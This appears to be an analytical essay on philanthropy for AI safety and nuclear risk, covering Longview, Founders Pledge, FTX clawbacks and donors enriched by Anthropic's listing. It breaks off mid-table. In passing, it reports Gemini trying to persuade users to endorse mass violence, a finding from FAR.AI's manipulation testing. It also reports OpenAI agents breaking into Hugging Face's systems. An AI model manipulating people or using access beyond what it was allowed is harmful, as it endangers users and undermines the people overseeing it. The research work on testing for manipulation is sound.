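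The recipients work on research, engineering, training, communications and advocacy to influence how companies develop advanced AI and how governments regulate it. Longview can use the fund to start new organisations and expand established ones. About $8.9 million was unspent in September 2025. A reserve like this lets the managers promise money before they have found a founder or published a request for proposals. However, donors who gave because they think AI is urgent may want to know how long it will remain unspent.

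By August 2026 Longview Philanthropy had removed both dollar totals from the page. It still gave the number of organisations, and offered people considering a gift of more than $100,000 its first report on the grants. Keeping projects confidential is a good reason to withhold some names, but publishing a total seems unlikely to harm anyone.

The Digital Sentience Fund is more open about its spending. Its manager, Zach Freitas-Groff, estimates that about half of recent grants and advised donations went to bringing people into the field, about 40% to research, a little over 10% to work with AI companies, and another 10% to other things such as communications. (These estimates add up to slightly more than 100%.) Around a tenth of the money for bringing people in and a quarter of the research money, or about 15% of the total, went to work on the place AI minds might have in society, including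 whether people could trade with them. Freitas-Groff wants this share to grow, along with the work with companies. He doubts that a funder can steer new researchers very precisely, since it can pay for lawyers instead of neuroscientists but can't make them study the topics it prefers.

Longview started its nuclear programme in December 2021. According to *New Nuclear Security Grantmaking Programme at Longview Philanthropy*, it first gave $1.6 million to the Council on Strategic Risks, an American think tank, and expected to grant up to $10 million at first. In December 2022 Longview withdrew that figure because it was looking for new funders. Carl Robichaud and Matthew Gentzel now manage the Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund. Robichaud led nuclear grantmaking at Carnegie Corporation of New York for more than a decade, and Gentzel worked on AI and security for OpenAI and the American government.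 The fund, which is private, sometimes added money to projects that the public Emerging Challenges Fund also supported, so donors to the public fund could see a small part of its work.

### A consortium for nuclear weapons

In April 2025 Longview joined Carnegie Corporation, Founders Pledge, PAX sapiens and an anonymous donor in a consortium to fund nuclear work. Axios' *Carnegie consortium commits $10.2 million to decipher nuke risks* (2025) reports that the members planned to spend the $10.2 million over two years and then raise more. Carnegie promised up to $4 million, according to Carnegie Corporation of New York's *New Philanthropic Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announced* (2025). Longview says it helped launch a $10 million consortium, but most or all of the other $6 million may have come from members besides Longview.

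The members announced the first 12 awards in January 2026, worth $5.44 million in all. Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announces First Round of Grant Awards* (2026) lists every award and the members that supported it:

| Recipient | Award | Subject | Longview among the backers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantic Council | $680,000 | Deterrence and managing escalation | Yes |
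| New America | $650,000 | Restoring deterrence after it fails | Yes |
| Massachusetts Institute of Technology | $600,000 | Verifying the ban on nuclear weapons in space | Yes |
| University of Wisconsin–Madison | $491,000 | Modelling the effects of nuclear war | Yes |
| Council on Strategic Risks | $487,000 | Talks on keeping nuclear weapons out of space | Yes |
| Verification Research, Training and Information Centre | $473,500 | Estimating China's nuclear programme from open sources | Yes |
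| Search for Common Ground | $450,000 | Modelling ways to reduce nuclear dangers | No |
| Inter Mediate | $440,000 | Crisis channels between nuclear rivals | No |
| Perry World House | $385,000 | Reducing uncertainty between the United States and China | Yes |
| Center for a New American Security | $317,500 | Avoiding nuclear use if the United States faces two wars | Yes |
| Foreign Policy Research Institute | $275,000 | Modelling nuclear escalation in orbit | Yes |
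| Carnegie Endowment for International Peace | $190,000 | A shared agenda for China and the West | Yes |

Unlike in an ordinary pooled fund, each member of the consortium chooses which proposals to support. Researchers can reach several funders with one application, and a project can go ahead even if most members dislike it. Carnegie was the only named member to back Search for Common Ground. The disadvantage is that an applicant who makes a bad first impression does so with nearly everyone who funds this work.

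Three of the awards, totaling a quarter of the money, concern weapons or escalation in space. The New America project is closer to Ruhl's argument that donors neglect what happens after the first nuclear strike. Its award is larger than the only past grant on his list that was definitely for research on controlling escalation.

A member listed as a backer of an award may have contributed little of the money. Carnegie lists itself and Founders Pledge as the backers of Inter Mediate's $440,000 award, but Founders Pledge paid only about $40,000 and supported no other award in the round. Longview helped fund ten awards totaling $4.55 million, each with at least one other funder, and Carnegie does not report how much each funder gave.

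The consortium has been unusually open about how it chooses proposals, publishing an analysis of who applied, what they proposed and how reviewers made their selections. This should help the applicants it turned down, about 97% of the total. The Swedish Global Challenges Foundation has since joined, and the members planned a second call for proposals in spring 2026.

### What Longview means by $50 million

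In November 2025 Longview announced that it had "directed over $50 million" to more than 50 projects that year. The figure covers grants from its public and private funds and gifts from individual donors it advised, including gifts that never passed through Longview's accounts but that it had some part in choosing. Grants from the funds are easier to define, since Longview chooses the recipient and sends the money.

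Longview's own figures account for about a quarter of the total:

| Source of the money | Amount | Can outsiders check the recipients? |
|---|---|---|
| Emerging Challenges Fund | About $1.5 million | Yes |
| Frontier AI Fund, December 2024 to September 2025 | $11.1 million | Not from Longview |
| Other private funds and donors' own gifts | About $37 million | Mostly not |

The last row is $50 million minus the other rows. It is approximate because the Frontier AI Fund's figure includes December 2024 and leaves out the end of 2025. Outsiders can check about 3% of the money grant by grant in Longview's own reports. They may learn of some other grants from the recipients, but Giving What We Can warns that many of Longview's recommendations are not public.

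Longview could make the number more informative by stating whether it counts money when it enters a fund or when it leaves, which makes a difference of nearly $9 million for the Frontier AI Fund. It could also separate the grants it chose from those where a client asked its opinion about a project they already meant to support. Neither change would reveal a client's name or a confidential project.

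The claim itself is plausible. Longview had two AI grantmakers in April 2025, expected to start 2026 with six, and listed ten by late 2026. Hiring at that rate would make little sense if it were moving only a few million dollars. Longview also expected to direct more money in 2026 than in 2025, but the year is not over, so there is no comparable total to check that against.

### Founders Pledge's fund for global catastrophic risks

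The Global Catastrophic Risks Fund at Founders Pledge is the closest surviving equivalent to Longview's public fund. Anyone can give to it, and Founders Pledge covers its running costs. At the fund's launch, Founders Pledge gave special attention to relations between the major powers, reasoning that these affect several of the largest risks. If the United States and China can't talk, they are less likely to agree on limits for AI or stop a military accident from becoming a war.

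Most of the fund's 2025 grants apply this idea. Founders Pledge reports ten:

| Recipient | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Center for Nonproliferation Studies and American Enterprise Institute | $400,000 | How to end a nuclear war after it starts |
| Pacific Forum | $250,000 | Talks between American, Chinese and Russian experts |
| Center for a New American Security | $250,000 | Talks on AI with Japan, South Korea and Taiwan |
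| INHR | $200,000 | Talks with Chinese experts on AI and biosecurity |
| Institute for Progress | $150,000 | A government placement on AI and biosecurity |
| Institute for Security and Technology | $140,000 | Planning for US–China talks on very advanced AI |
| Tarbell Center | $100,000 | Journalism about AI |
| Arms Control Negotiation Academy | $100,000 | Teaching arms control experts about AI |
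| Brookings and Hoover institutions | $50,000 | Briefing officials on existing US–China talks |
| Inter Mediate | About $40,000 | Its share of the consortium's award |

Six of these grants, totalling $930,000, paid for *Track II* diplomacy, in which experts and former officials from rival countries meet unofficially. They can discuss proposals that a serving diplomat would need permission to mention. If both sides find a proposal workable, they take it home to people in government. They also get to know someone on the other side they can call in a crisis. Founders Pledge's *Global Catastrophic Risks Program* estimates that all philanthropic funding for such talks involving the United States comes to $1 million to $4 million a year. Founders Pledge's own 2025 grants would then make up between about a quarter and nearly all of that funding.

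Such limited funding makes the work look neglected, but experts in these talks may agree on a sensible rule and then find that nobody in either government wants to hear about it. Two of the grants address this problem directly, and they were among the three smallest diplomatic grants. The Brookings and Hoover grant paid for roundtables and briefings for administration officials, and the Institute for Security and Technology is planning talks on subjects that the current administration cares about. A donor could reasonably ask whether another dialogue is worth more than making sure officials listen to the existing ones.

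The largest grant came from the fund's own research. Ruhl had argued for work on limiting a nuclear war, and Founders Pledge then developed a project with the arms control expert Jeffrey Lewis instead of waiting for a proposal. Kori Schake of the American Enterprise Institute is also working on it. Working together should make it easier for Lewis's and Schake's institutions to reach people with different politics.

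The 2025 list includes biosecurity only where it overlaps with AI, even though Founders Pledge calls the field "severely underfunded". Founders Pledge works with Coefficient Giving on biosecurity and tries to bring in other donors. That may be sensible for a small team, but it fits poorly with Founders Pledge's claim that it can fund work the largest funders are too slow, too constrained by politics or too closely tied to particular people to support.

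The fund has had more trouble spending money than raising it. Its accounts at the end of 2025 were:

| | 2025 | Since launch |
|---|---|---|
| Contributed | $8.25 million | $10.93 million |
| Granted | $1.68 million | $3.57 million |
| Balance on 3 December 2025 | | $7.46 million |

At the 2025 rate, the balance would have lasted more than four years. Founders Pledge promises on its donation page that the fund grants out everything it receives and "is not an investment vehicle", so donors presumably did not expect grants to take that long. Founders Pledge explained that much of the money arrived late in 2025 and that it would spend most of it in the coming quarters.

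Some of it has since gone to AI. Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) describes five grants worth $1.16 million. The fund paid about $965,000 of this, or 13% of its December balance, and Founders Pledge members gave the rest. Unless the fund also made very large grants in other fields, most of the money was still unspent in the summer.

The biggest of the five gave FAR.AI $500,000 to test whether AI systems will manipulate people. FAR.AI had earlier found that Google's Gemini would try to persuade users to endorse mass violence, although it refused the same request when asked directly. Founders Pledge reports that Google then built its own tests and cut Gemini's compliance rate by more than 50 percentage points. This is one of the clearest results any of these funders can cite, though it came before the grant. Apart Research received $200,000 for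 similar tests, and the EvalEval Coalition received $63,000 for a public dashboard so officials can compare results from different laboratories.

Most of this money was meant to help the European Union's AI Office, which was due to gain powers to enforce the AI Act on 2 August 2026 but lacked ways to measure manipulation. Founders Pledge dates its grants to FAR.AI and Apart to June, about two months before the deadline. The groups may not have been ready to take the money sooner, but a fund that advertises its speed and held $7 million in December should explain why it did not fund urgent work until June.

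Of the other two grants, one gave the Centre for Long-Term Resilience $100,000 for polling and press work to protect Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests new models, from political neglect. The other gave Future Matters, a non-profit in Berlin, about $300,000 to run coordination groups for roughly 130 organisations working on AI policy and biosecurity.

The leadership has changed quickly. Ruhl managed the fund when the nuclear consortium launched in April 2025, and remained one of its leaders into 2026. Libbie Prescott led the wider programme in 2025, according to Founders Pledge's *Reducing global catastrophic risks*. By July 2026 Founders Pledge listed neither of them on the team. Matt Lerner, its head of research since 2021, had taken over the programme with one researcher and one research assistant. New donors are therefore relying on different people from those who chose most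 of the 2025 grants.

Like Longview, Founders Pledge directs money outside its fund. It lists three grants that its managers investigated and other philanthropists paid for in 2023 and 2024. The two largest were $3 million to launch a new organisation and $2.5 million for a nuclear project at the Carnegie Endowment. The three grants totalled $5.7 million, more than the $3.6 million the fund itself had granted by the end of 2025. Unlike Longview, Founders Pledge publishes these advised grants individually, which shows that an adviser can do so and still keep some major donors.

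### Whether policy grants buy influence

Many of the grants above are meant to change what governments do. Longview's $150,000 to the Horizon Institute for Public Service helped place technical experts in government, and Founders Pledge funded the Institute for Progress for a similar purpose. Critics say such grants buy political influence. If a donor's programme selects and pays the people who advise a minister or a member of Congress, those advisers may bring the donor's concerns into the drafting of rules. This can happen without anyone instructing them, if the programme chooses people who already agree with the donor.

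The usual reply is that governments need the expertise and can't easily hire it. Founders Pledge describes the American, British and European bodies that test AI as small teams that must rely on outside help for their basic work. If philanthropists don't pay for that help, AI companies may be the only other source, and they have a much more obvious interest in weak rules. The host office can also reject a candidate or ignore an expert's advice.

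These are good reasons for officials to accept outside experts, but they don't show that the choice of experts is neutral. A programme that mostly recruits people worried about extreme AI risks will make those risks seem more important to officials than, for example, discrimination by hiring software. Horizon and its funders could answer the charge better by publishing who paid for each placement and what views the experts later supported. If many opposed rules their funders wanted, the charge would look weak.

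A 2026 article in The Stanford Review, a student newspaper, accuses effective altruists of a "premeditated effort" to win public support for slowing AI down. It argues that they exploited a July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Later that month, 1,300 employees of AI companies signed an open letter asking the government to slow automated AI development. Two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped to organise the letter, and the article traces their staff and money back to effective altruist groups.

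The article's link to Longview is Page Hedley, one of Guidelight's leaders, whom it describes as a director at Longview from 2024 to 2025. The newspaper also reports that Longview received $17.9 million from the FTX Future Fund, more than the $15 million listed in the EA Forum's entry for the period up to July 2022. A later grant could explain the difference. The article is less careful in presenting Jaan Tallinn as the founder and current leader of the Future of Life Institute, which he co-founded with the physicist Max Tegmark and others.

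The article offers no evidence that Longview paid for the letter or helped plan it. A former employee and an old grant from FTX are worth disclosing, but they show only that people in a small field know each other. The evidence of a plan is also thin. The newspaper finds it suspicious that the *Wall Street Journal* published an interview with a departing Anthropic researcher 18 minutes before he announced his resignation online. Newspapers often agree on the timing of an interview in advance, so this shows that he prepared his announcement, but little about who else was involved.

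Founders Pledge's grant to Future Matters is better evidence of coordination than anything the article reports about Longview, and it is public. Founders Pledge wants the 130 organisations to respond to the next major AI model "as one effort". But it made the grant because the organisations had responded badly to the previous model, duplicating work and contradicting each other in public. Groups that disorganised in the spring are unlikely to have run a carefully planned campaign in July, although some could have worked together.

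Longview can't answer the accusation as easily because of how it runs its largest known fund. The Frontier AI Fund supports communications and advocacy, and Longview does not publish the names of the fund's 18 recipients, so readers can't learn from Longview whether Guidelight or Encode is among them. Longview could settle the question by saying whether it has ever funded either group.

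## Replacing lost money and widening the donor base after FTX

The FTX grant that The Stanford Review holds against Longview came from the FTX Future Fund, which lasted nine months and in that time became one of the largest funders of work on the long-term future. When the fund closed in November 2022, its grantees lost money it had promised them, and many came under pressure to return money they had already spent.

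### What the Future Fund promised

Four months after the Future Fund launched, *Future Fund June 2022 Update* (Beckstead, leopold and colleagues, 2022) reported 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million. The fund's staff had found 25 of these themselves, worth $73 million. Another 69 came from an open call that drew more than 1,700 applications. The remaining 168 came from *regrantors*, outsiders who each had a budget of $100,000 to a few million dollars to spend on the fund's behalf.

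The fund expected to make another $25 million in grants soon. It had also set aside over $100 million for the regrantors, who had used only $31 million. If they had spent the rest, the fund's commitments would have passed $225 million by the autumn.

It is unclear how much of this the fund paid. The EA Forum's *Future Fund* entry puts its grants at around $100 million, less than the fund had counted by June. A copy of its public list, *ftx grants*, has 112 entries that add up to about $91 million. The missing grants must include some large ones, because the fund's 119 smallest came to only $2 million. None of these totals separates money already paid from money still to be paid. For example, the list includes $1 million for the Federation of American Scientists to employ a researcher and an assistant for three years. If the fund paid such grants in yearly instalments, a recipient would have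 received at most one before the money stopped.

Effective altruist organisations had the largest share of the $132 million, at $34 million. Biosecurity had $30 million and AI had $20 million, so the collapse threatened more money for biosecurity than for AI.

### How grantees coped

Grantees with no other funder were the least likely to survive. According to Effective Ventures' *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 30 June 2023* (2023), Project Solve, which tried to interest young people in global problems, closed because FTX had been its only funder. The Atlas Fellowship, a programme for talented teenagers to which the Future Fund had promised $5 million, survived as a separate organisation. It left Effective Ventures' British charity with a £1.4 million shortfall, which the charity covered from its general funds.

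Grantees that had already received FTX money couldn't safely spend it, because the bankruptcy estate might demand it back. Effective Ventures ring-fenced everything its British charity had received from the FTX Foundation for this reason. A charity in this position may need an emergency loan even if it has a year's salaries in the bank.

Most of the projects under Effective Ventures survived. According to the accounts, all the affected projects had changed their plans or found other funding. Donations to the British charity rose from about £55.5 million in the year before the collapse to £61.2 million in the year of the collapse. Its average staff rose from 49 to 102, partly because new projects had joined. The charity names individual donors and Open Philanthropy as its main sources of income.

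Open Philanthropy also invited emergency applications from FTX grantees in AI safety, biosecurity and effective altruism. This was probably the quickest way to save good projects, but it made the ones it saved more dependent on the largest remaining funder.

### What Longview received

The Future Fund's public list has one grant to Longview, of $15 million, for "independent grantmaking on global priorities research, nuclear weapons policy, and other longtermist issues". It is the largest grant on the list and about a sixth of the list's total value. The fund and Longview also jointly recommended $900,000 for a blogging prize. Even if the whole prize is counted as Longview's, the two add up to $15.9 million, $2 million less than the $17.9 million The Stanford Review reports. The newspaper gives no source for its figure, and the difference may be due to a later grant or a one-digit error.

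The list shows what the fund promised, but its payments to Longview have to be traced through Effective Ventures, because Longview was one of its projects until 1 February 2024. A commenter under a post by Habryka summarised the court filing on the $22.5 million that Effective Ventures' American charity received from FTX in 2022. About $2.5 million was for the Atlas Fellowship, and roughly $750,000 each was for the Long-Term Future Fund and Giving What We Can. Most of the rest, up to $18.5 million, was for Longview and the Centre for Effective Altruism, though the summary doesn't give each one's share.

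The British charity received another $4.2 million. Even if all of that was also for Longview and the Centre, the two received at most about $22.8 million through Effective Ventures. The Future Fund had promised them a total of $28.9 million, according to its list. At least one of them therefore did not get its full grant this way, although either could have received money by another route.

Effective Ventures later repaid everything it had received from FTX in 2022, including any money meant for Longview. Longview therefore did not keep the $15 million, and it may not have received all of it in the first place. The amount Longview had passed on to other organisations before November isn't public. Part of the grant was intended for nuclear work, so its loss is consistent with Longview's search for new nuclear funders a month after the collapse.

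### How clawbacks worked

A company that gives money away when it can't pay its debts is in effect giving away its creditors' money. Bankruptcy law lets the company's estate demand such gifts back, even from a charity that knew nothing about any fraud. The estate generally has to show that the company was insolvent and that it received nothing of similar value in return. Charities can do little to dispute the second point, because a donor isn't buying anything, but they have a better defence if the gift is old.

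The Effective Ventures settlement followed this pattern. FTX asked a Delaware bankruptcy judge in November 2023 to approve the American charity's part, according to *FTX Strikes Deal To Recoup $22.5M In Charitable Donations* (Cameron, 2023). The two charities paid $26,786,503 in all, equal to 100% of what they had received in 2022, according to Effective Ventures' *EV updates FTX settlement and the future of EV*.

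The estate gave up its claim to about $2.7 million that the American charity had received in 2018 and 2019. A commenter under Habryka's post thought the charity had a much better defence for those gifts. FTX's sister company Alameda may still have been solvent in 2018, and most of the money had arrived more than four years before the bankruptcy. The commenter also guessed that Effective Ventures had no workable defence for the 2022 gifts and settled in return for keeping the older ones.

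Effective Ventures promised that new donations would not pay for the settlement. All the settlement money came either from FTX or from donors who knew about and supported this use. Habryka guessed that Open Philanthropy had covered the cost, but Effective Ventures didn't confirm this. Whoever paid, a project that had already spent its FTX grant kept the benefit, and another donor had that much less to give elsewhere.

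Effective Ventures was a large target for the FTX estate. *FTX Examiner Report*, Molly's post from Open Philanthropy's legal team, quotes a court-appointed examiner on how the estate chose whom to pursue. The estate's lawyers worked down from the largest of more than 1,200 charitable donations and concluded that the smallest would cost more to recover than they were worth. By the time of the examiner's report in 2024, they had collected about $70 million from more than 50 non-profits without suing any of them. That is an average of roughly $1.4 million, and Effective Ventures alone may account for well over a third of the total.

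Molly knew of many people with grants under $50,000 who had received demands, although the cost of recovering small grants should have reassured individual researchers. At $1,000 an hour, 30 hours of a lawyer's time would cost as much as a $30,000 grant. A letter costs very little to send, but the recipient has to pay for a lawyer or worry alone. People who had received FTX money through Effective Ventures may have had an additional defence, because they were one step further from the original gift.

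The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI) also returned all its FTX funds. The Future Fund's list includes a $100,000 grant to help BERI hire a second operations employee. Stanford University promised to return all of its FTX gifts, which were largely for pandemic research. The gifts totaled $5.5 million according to the estate's lawsuit, as reported in Blockworks' *Stanford University to return FTX donations worth $5.5M*. A university can cover that sum from its budget, but a charity with two employees may have to close if it must repay as much.

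Ross Rheingans-Yoo, who had worked on FTX's charitable giving, wanted $650,000 of his bonus to go to Manifold for Charity, the non-profit behind the grant platform Manifund. According to Bloomberg Law's *Ex-FTX Employee Fights to Give Bonus to Effective Altruist Group* (2025), he was still fighting the FTX Recovery Trust over the money in September 2025, nearly three years after FTX's collapse.

The clawbacks also exposed the risk of sharing a legal structure. Effective Ventures housed more than a dozen projects in the same legal entities, so a claim over one project's grant could endanger the others, including those that had taken nothing from FTX. An investigation by the law firm Mintz found no evidence that anyone at Effective Ventures had known of the fraud. Britain's charity regulator also found no wrongdoing and confirmed that the trustees "acted diligently and quickly", according to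 a statement by Effective Ventures (2024). The trustees nevertheless decided to turn every project into an independent organisation, and Longview was among the first to leave.

### Measuring dependence on one funder

A good way to measure how much a field depends on a few funders is to square each funder's share of the money, add the squares, and divide 1 by the sum. This is better than counting funders, because a field with one very large donor and nine tiny ones has ten funders but still can't survive without the large one. Economists use the same sum of squares to measure market concentration.

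Take four funders with shares of 60%, 20%, 10% and 10%:

0.6² + 0.2² + 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.42

1 / 0.42 ≈ 2.4

The field's funding is about as concentrated as if it came from 2.4 equal funders. On this measure, four funders with 25% each would score 4, and a single funder would score 1.

The only recent estimate for AI safety is the one from Longterm Wiki, which has Coefficient Giving supplying about 60% of external funding in 2024. Nobody has published reliable shares for everyone else. Fortunately the result doesn't depend much on them. If one other funder gave the remaining 40%, the score would be 1.9, and if thousands of small donors gave it, the score would be close to 2.8. A mistake about Coefficient's own share could matter more:

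| Largest funder's share | Score if one other funder gives the rest | Score if very many small donors give the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| 60% | 1.9 | 2.8 |
| 70% | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| 80% | 1.5 | 1.6 |

AI safety therefore had the equivalent of two or three funders in 2024, unless the 60% figure is badly wrong. More money has come in since, including through Longview's private funds, but Coefficient may have increased its spending too. Without a new total, nobody can say whether the equivalent number of funders has risen or fallen.

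The same method works for a single organisation. By July 2022 Longview's two known institutional grants were $15 million from the Future Fund and $500,000 from Open Philanthropy, which gives a score of 1.07. Including its private backers would raise the score, but they don't publish what they gave. Open Philanthropy has since become Longview's largest known backer, so after FTX Longview seems to have replaced one dominant institutional funder with another that is far more stable.

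The score doesn't measure how stable each donor's funding is. An organisation that received half its money from FTX and half from Open Philanthropy would have scored 2 in October 2022, twice as high as one funded by Open Philanthropy alone. By December, the one funded by Open Philanthropy alone was in a much better financial position. The score also treats donors as independent even when their wealth may rise and fall together, as that of Anthropic's employees will.

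### What more funders would bring, and what they cost

Suppose each funder has a 10% chance of leaving in any given year, independently of the others. An organisation with one funder has a 10% chance of losing its whole income this year. With four equal funders, the chance of losing everything is 1 in 10,000, and the chance of losing at least half is about 5%. The organisation will lose at least one funder in about a third of years, but it can usually cope with that by delaying a hire.

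Grantees can lose a funder that still has money. In 2024 Open Philanthropy withdrew from several areas, including digital minds, because its main donors had become unwilling to support some of the work its staff had been funding. For research groups that relied on it, the effect was much the same as a funder's bankruptcy, except that they did not have to return grants they had already received.

The withdrawal is the clearest evidence for having other donors in place beforehand. Longview's Digital Sentience Fund now raises private money for research on digital minds, so researchers with good proposals have another place to apply. If a few such donors had been available in 2023, researchers might not have needed a rescue. A funder can also avoid a subject for sensible reasons that have little to do with whether the work is worth doing, such as limited staff or a reputation to protect.

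Having a second funder also makes it easier for an organisation to refuse a funder's demands, such as dropping a programme or hiring a particular director. An organisation with only one funder may lose its whole budget by refusing, while one with four equal funders risks a quarter of it. People may also criticise a funder more freely when they can find work elsewhere, which was one of the reasons EA Funds gave for separating from Open Philanthropy.

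Raising money from more funders takes more time. If a director spends three weeks a year on proposals, meetings and reports for each funder, six funders take eighteen weeks. For an organisation of four people, the sixth funder may not be worth having unless its grant is large. Funders can agree among themselves to accept a standard report, which would help a good deal.

Coordination also gets harder with more funders. If three groups are about to build the same safety test, one large funder can see the overlap and fund only the best. Six funders who don't talk to each other may fund all three groups, or fund none because each is waiting for the others.

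New donors usually know less about the field than a grantmaker with ten years' experience. Someone has to teach them, and in the meantime they may fund whoever presents best. A donor who lets an experienced adviser decide avoids most of these mistakes, but brings the field money without much judgement of their own.

### Where the other money has come from

Several funders and advisers have tried to bring in new donors or give more people a say over grants:

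| Source | Money so far | Who pays | Who chooses the grants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longview's Frontier AI Fund | $20 million raised by September 2025 | Donors giving over $100,000 | Longview's AI team |
| Coefficient Giving's funds for outside donors | Over $200 million committed in 2025, across all causes | Donors giving from $250,000 a year | Coefficient's staff |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Tens of millions of dollars a year | Mainly Jaan Tallinn | Recommenders picked for each round |
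| Manifund | $1 million in one planned round | Individual donors | Regrantors and reviewers |
| Risks and Resilience Fund | About $1.45 million, £432,000 and €122,000 by July 2026 | The public | The managers of two other funds |

Longview's second tier addresses the problem more directly than the other remedies, because it brings in people who were already worried about AI but gave too little for the full service. Nobody outside Longview can tell how much the tier has raised, because the Frontier AI Fund also accepts much larger gifts. The tier probably can't replace a billionaire by itself. It would take 150 gifts of $100,000 to match what the Future Fund promised Longview in one grant, or nearly 22,000 gifts of the average size that Longview's public fund receives.

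Coefficient has the largest total in the table, but much of that money supports work on lead poisoning and economic growth. Its funds bring in more donors, but Coefficient already dominates the field, and its staff still choose the grants. That may well be a good way to spend the money.

Tallinn's money is the most important alternative to Coefficient's. Longterm Wiki's *Grant to AI Futures Project* lists 467 grants by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and the few it shows range from $55,000 to $2 million. The AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts about AI, received $1,535,000 in 2025 and a matching pledge of another $500,000. A matching pledge gives the recipient a reason to find other donors, so Tallinn can use it to reduce a group's dependence on him. But a field that relies on two very rich families instead of one is still vulnerable, because if either changes its plans, hundreds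 of people have to find other funding at once.

The Risks and Resilience Fund has the most donors but the least influence over grants. It received thousands of separate gifts and split the money equally between two existing funds, without adding its own assessment of individual projects.

Wealthy donors who want advice from someone other than Longview can also try the Astralis Foundation, which makes grants on AI, or the Effective Institutions Project, which advises funders on how to improve powerful institutions. The Effective Institutions Project is useful for donors mainly interested in how governments make decisions. Astralis is connected to the rest of the field through its former head of AI grants, who now runs EA Funds' Transformative AI Fund.

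### What the regranting experiment found

Regranting is the reverse of a pooled fund, because it takes money from one or two people and lets many others spend it. It offers no protection against a collapse like FTX's, because all the regrantors lose their budgets at once. It might still lead to more varied grants.

The Future Fund ran the largest test of the idea. Beckstead and colleagues gave budgets to more than 100 people and usually approved the grants they recommended within 72 hours. Staff checked mainly for possible harm, conflicts of interest and effects on the community, and otherwise trusted the regrantor's judgment. One regrantor read a law student's paper on the Biological Weapons Convention and offered to fund him to work on biosecurity. The fund approved the $175,000 grant within a day, before the student had to answer an offer from a law firm.

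Most of the regrants seemed to go to opportunities that the staff would not otherwise have known about. The staff thought the regrants were about as good as the fund's other grants, and spent less than half as much time per dollar on them as on the open call. These were early impressions from people who had designed the programme, a few months after it began. They planned a proper review for October 2022, a month before FTX collapsed.

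The staff also estimated that they would probably have been happy to make about 80% of the regrants, by value, without giving the regrantors special deference. So an outsider's judgement may have changed the decision on roughly $6 million of the $31 million. For the rest, the regrantors mostly helped by finding projects that the staff would have liked anyway. More than half of the regrantors had made no grants, while some very active ones had spent their whole budgets and received more, so well under 100 people influenced where the money went.

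Manifund is now helping to run a smaller version of the Future Fund's regranting program, with grants of $5,000 to $50,000 and public applications, reviews and decisions. Publishing the reviews should let donors learn which reviewers are good. The Future Fund's regrantors never had time to build that kind of track record.

### Whether more donors means more independent judgement

The concentration score can also measure who decides. Suppose the four funders in the earlier example give $60 million, $20 million, $10 million and $10 million a year, and new donors then add another $60 million:

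| What happens | Score by who pays | Score by who decides |
|---|---|---|
| No new money | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| One new donor gives all $60 million and decides alone | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| Thirty new donors give $2 million each and decide separately | 5.9 | 5.9 |
| The same thirty all follow one independent adviser | 5.9 | 3.3 |
| The same thirty follow an adviser who always agrees with the largest funder | 5.9 | 1.7 |

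In the last row, the field has 30 more donors and less independent judgement than it started with. It would survive the loss of any one donor much more easily, but a project that the largest funder dislikes would have fewer other funders to apply to.

The Future Fund was partly an example of this. Beckstead, who led it, had worked at both Open Philanthropy and the Long-Term Future Fund, and MacAskill was on his team. The money came from a new source, but the people spending it had helped shape the older funders. They also expected most of the best grants their staff found would have been funded anyway.

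Longview's clients today probably fall between the last two rows. Coefficient pays much of Longview's running costs, but Longview also looks for projects that the largest donors underfund, and it kept raising money for digital minds after Open Philanthropy left the area.

Members of the nuclear consortium work together but choose their own grants. If an AI consortium worked the same way, a new donor could use the other members' research and still disagree with their conclusions.

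A donor can also do this alone. Someone who gives $2 million a year through Longview could let a specialist with no ties to Coefficient or its grantees allocate $200,000 of it. Some of the specialist's grants would probably be worse than Longview's. After three years the donor could compare the two sets of grants and would know whether the specialist had found anything Longview missed.

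## Advising donors whose wealth comes from AI companies

The largest group of new donors these advisers can reach owes its wealth to Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models. The company listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 at $83 a share. That price valued it at about $1.5 trillion, including employees' options and restricted shares, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever*.

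Anthropic's shares closed at $97.17 on the first day, fell as low as $73.85 on 25 November and recovered to $106.45 by the end of the month, according to finanzen.at's *Anthropic Stock Is Following SpaceX's Path. Should Investors Be Concerned?* (2026). On 1 December they traded at about $112. Any dollar figure for Anthropic philanthropy therefore depends heavily on when it was calculated.

### Promised, transferred and granted

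Anthropic's seven founders have promised to give away 80% of their equity. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists their holdings from the prospectus, which total 1.7 billion shares. The pledged shares were worth about $113 billion at the offer price, close to the $112 billion in an Associated Press report carried by WFTV. They were worth $101 billion at the November low and $152 billion six days later. That increase of roughly $51 billion is about two and a half times what Tuna and Moskovitz have left to give.

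The promise does not bind the founders. According to *Anthropic kurucuları hisselerinin yüzde 80'ini ayırdı!*, an article in the Turkish newspaper Takvim, the listing documents state that the founders can withdraw it, and they have not yet distributed any of the money. Their commitment is therefore weaker than the legally binding one Founders Pledge asks of its members.

Anthropic has also set aside 5% of its shares, nearly 850 million, for a new Public Benefit Fund. Business Today's *Anthropic commits 5% of its shares to public benefit fund* describes the fund as a company that Anthropic will wholly own, subject to stockholder approval. It can give to non-profits or pay people directly, but it may not use its shares for lobbying or political contributions. The board may add another 2% of Anthropic's shares each time the company's value rises by half. The first threshold is $124.50 a share,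 about 11% above the price on 1 December.

Anthropic keeps control of the shares in this fund, so outside advisers cannot expect to direct them. Its main example of what the fund could address is AI's effect on jobs, and it has not indicated how much the fund might spend on catastrophic risks.

Employees' own gifts matter more to advisers. Anthropic adds three shares for each share that longer-serving staff give to charity, and one for each share that newer staff give, according to UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*, citing TechCrunch. The lower rate applies to people whose offer letters came on or after 17 May 2024. About half of employees take part, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic commits 5 percent of its stock*. Anthropic has reserved more than 550 million shares to match pledges made before 30 September. TechCrunch estimates that the pledges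 themselves are worth about $23 billion, or roughly 240 million shares at the price it seems to have used.

| Commitment | Shares | Value at $83 | Value at $112 | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
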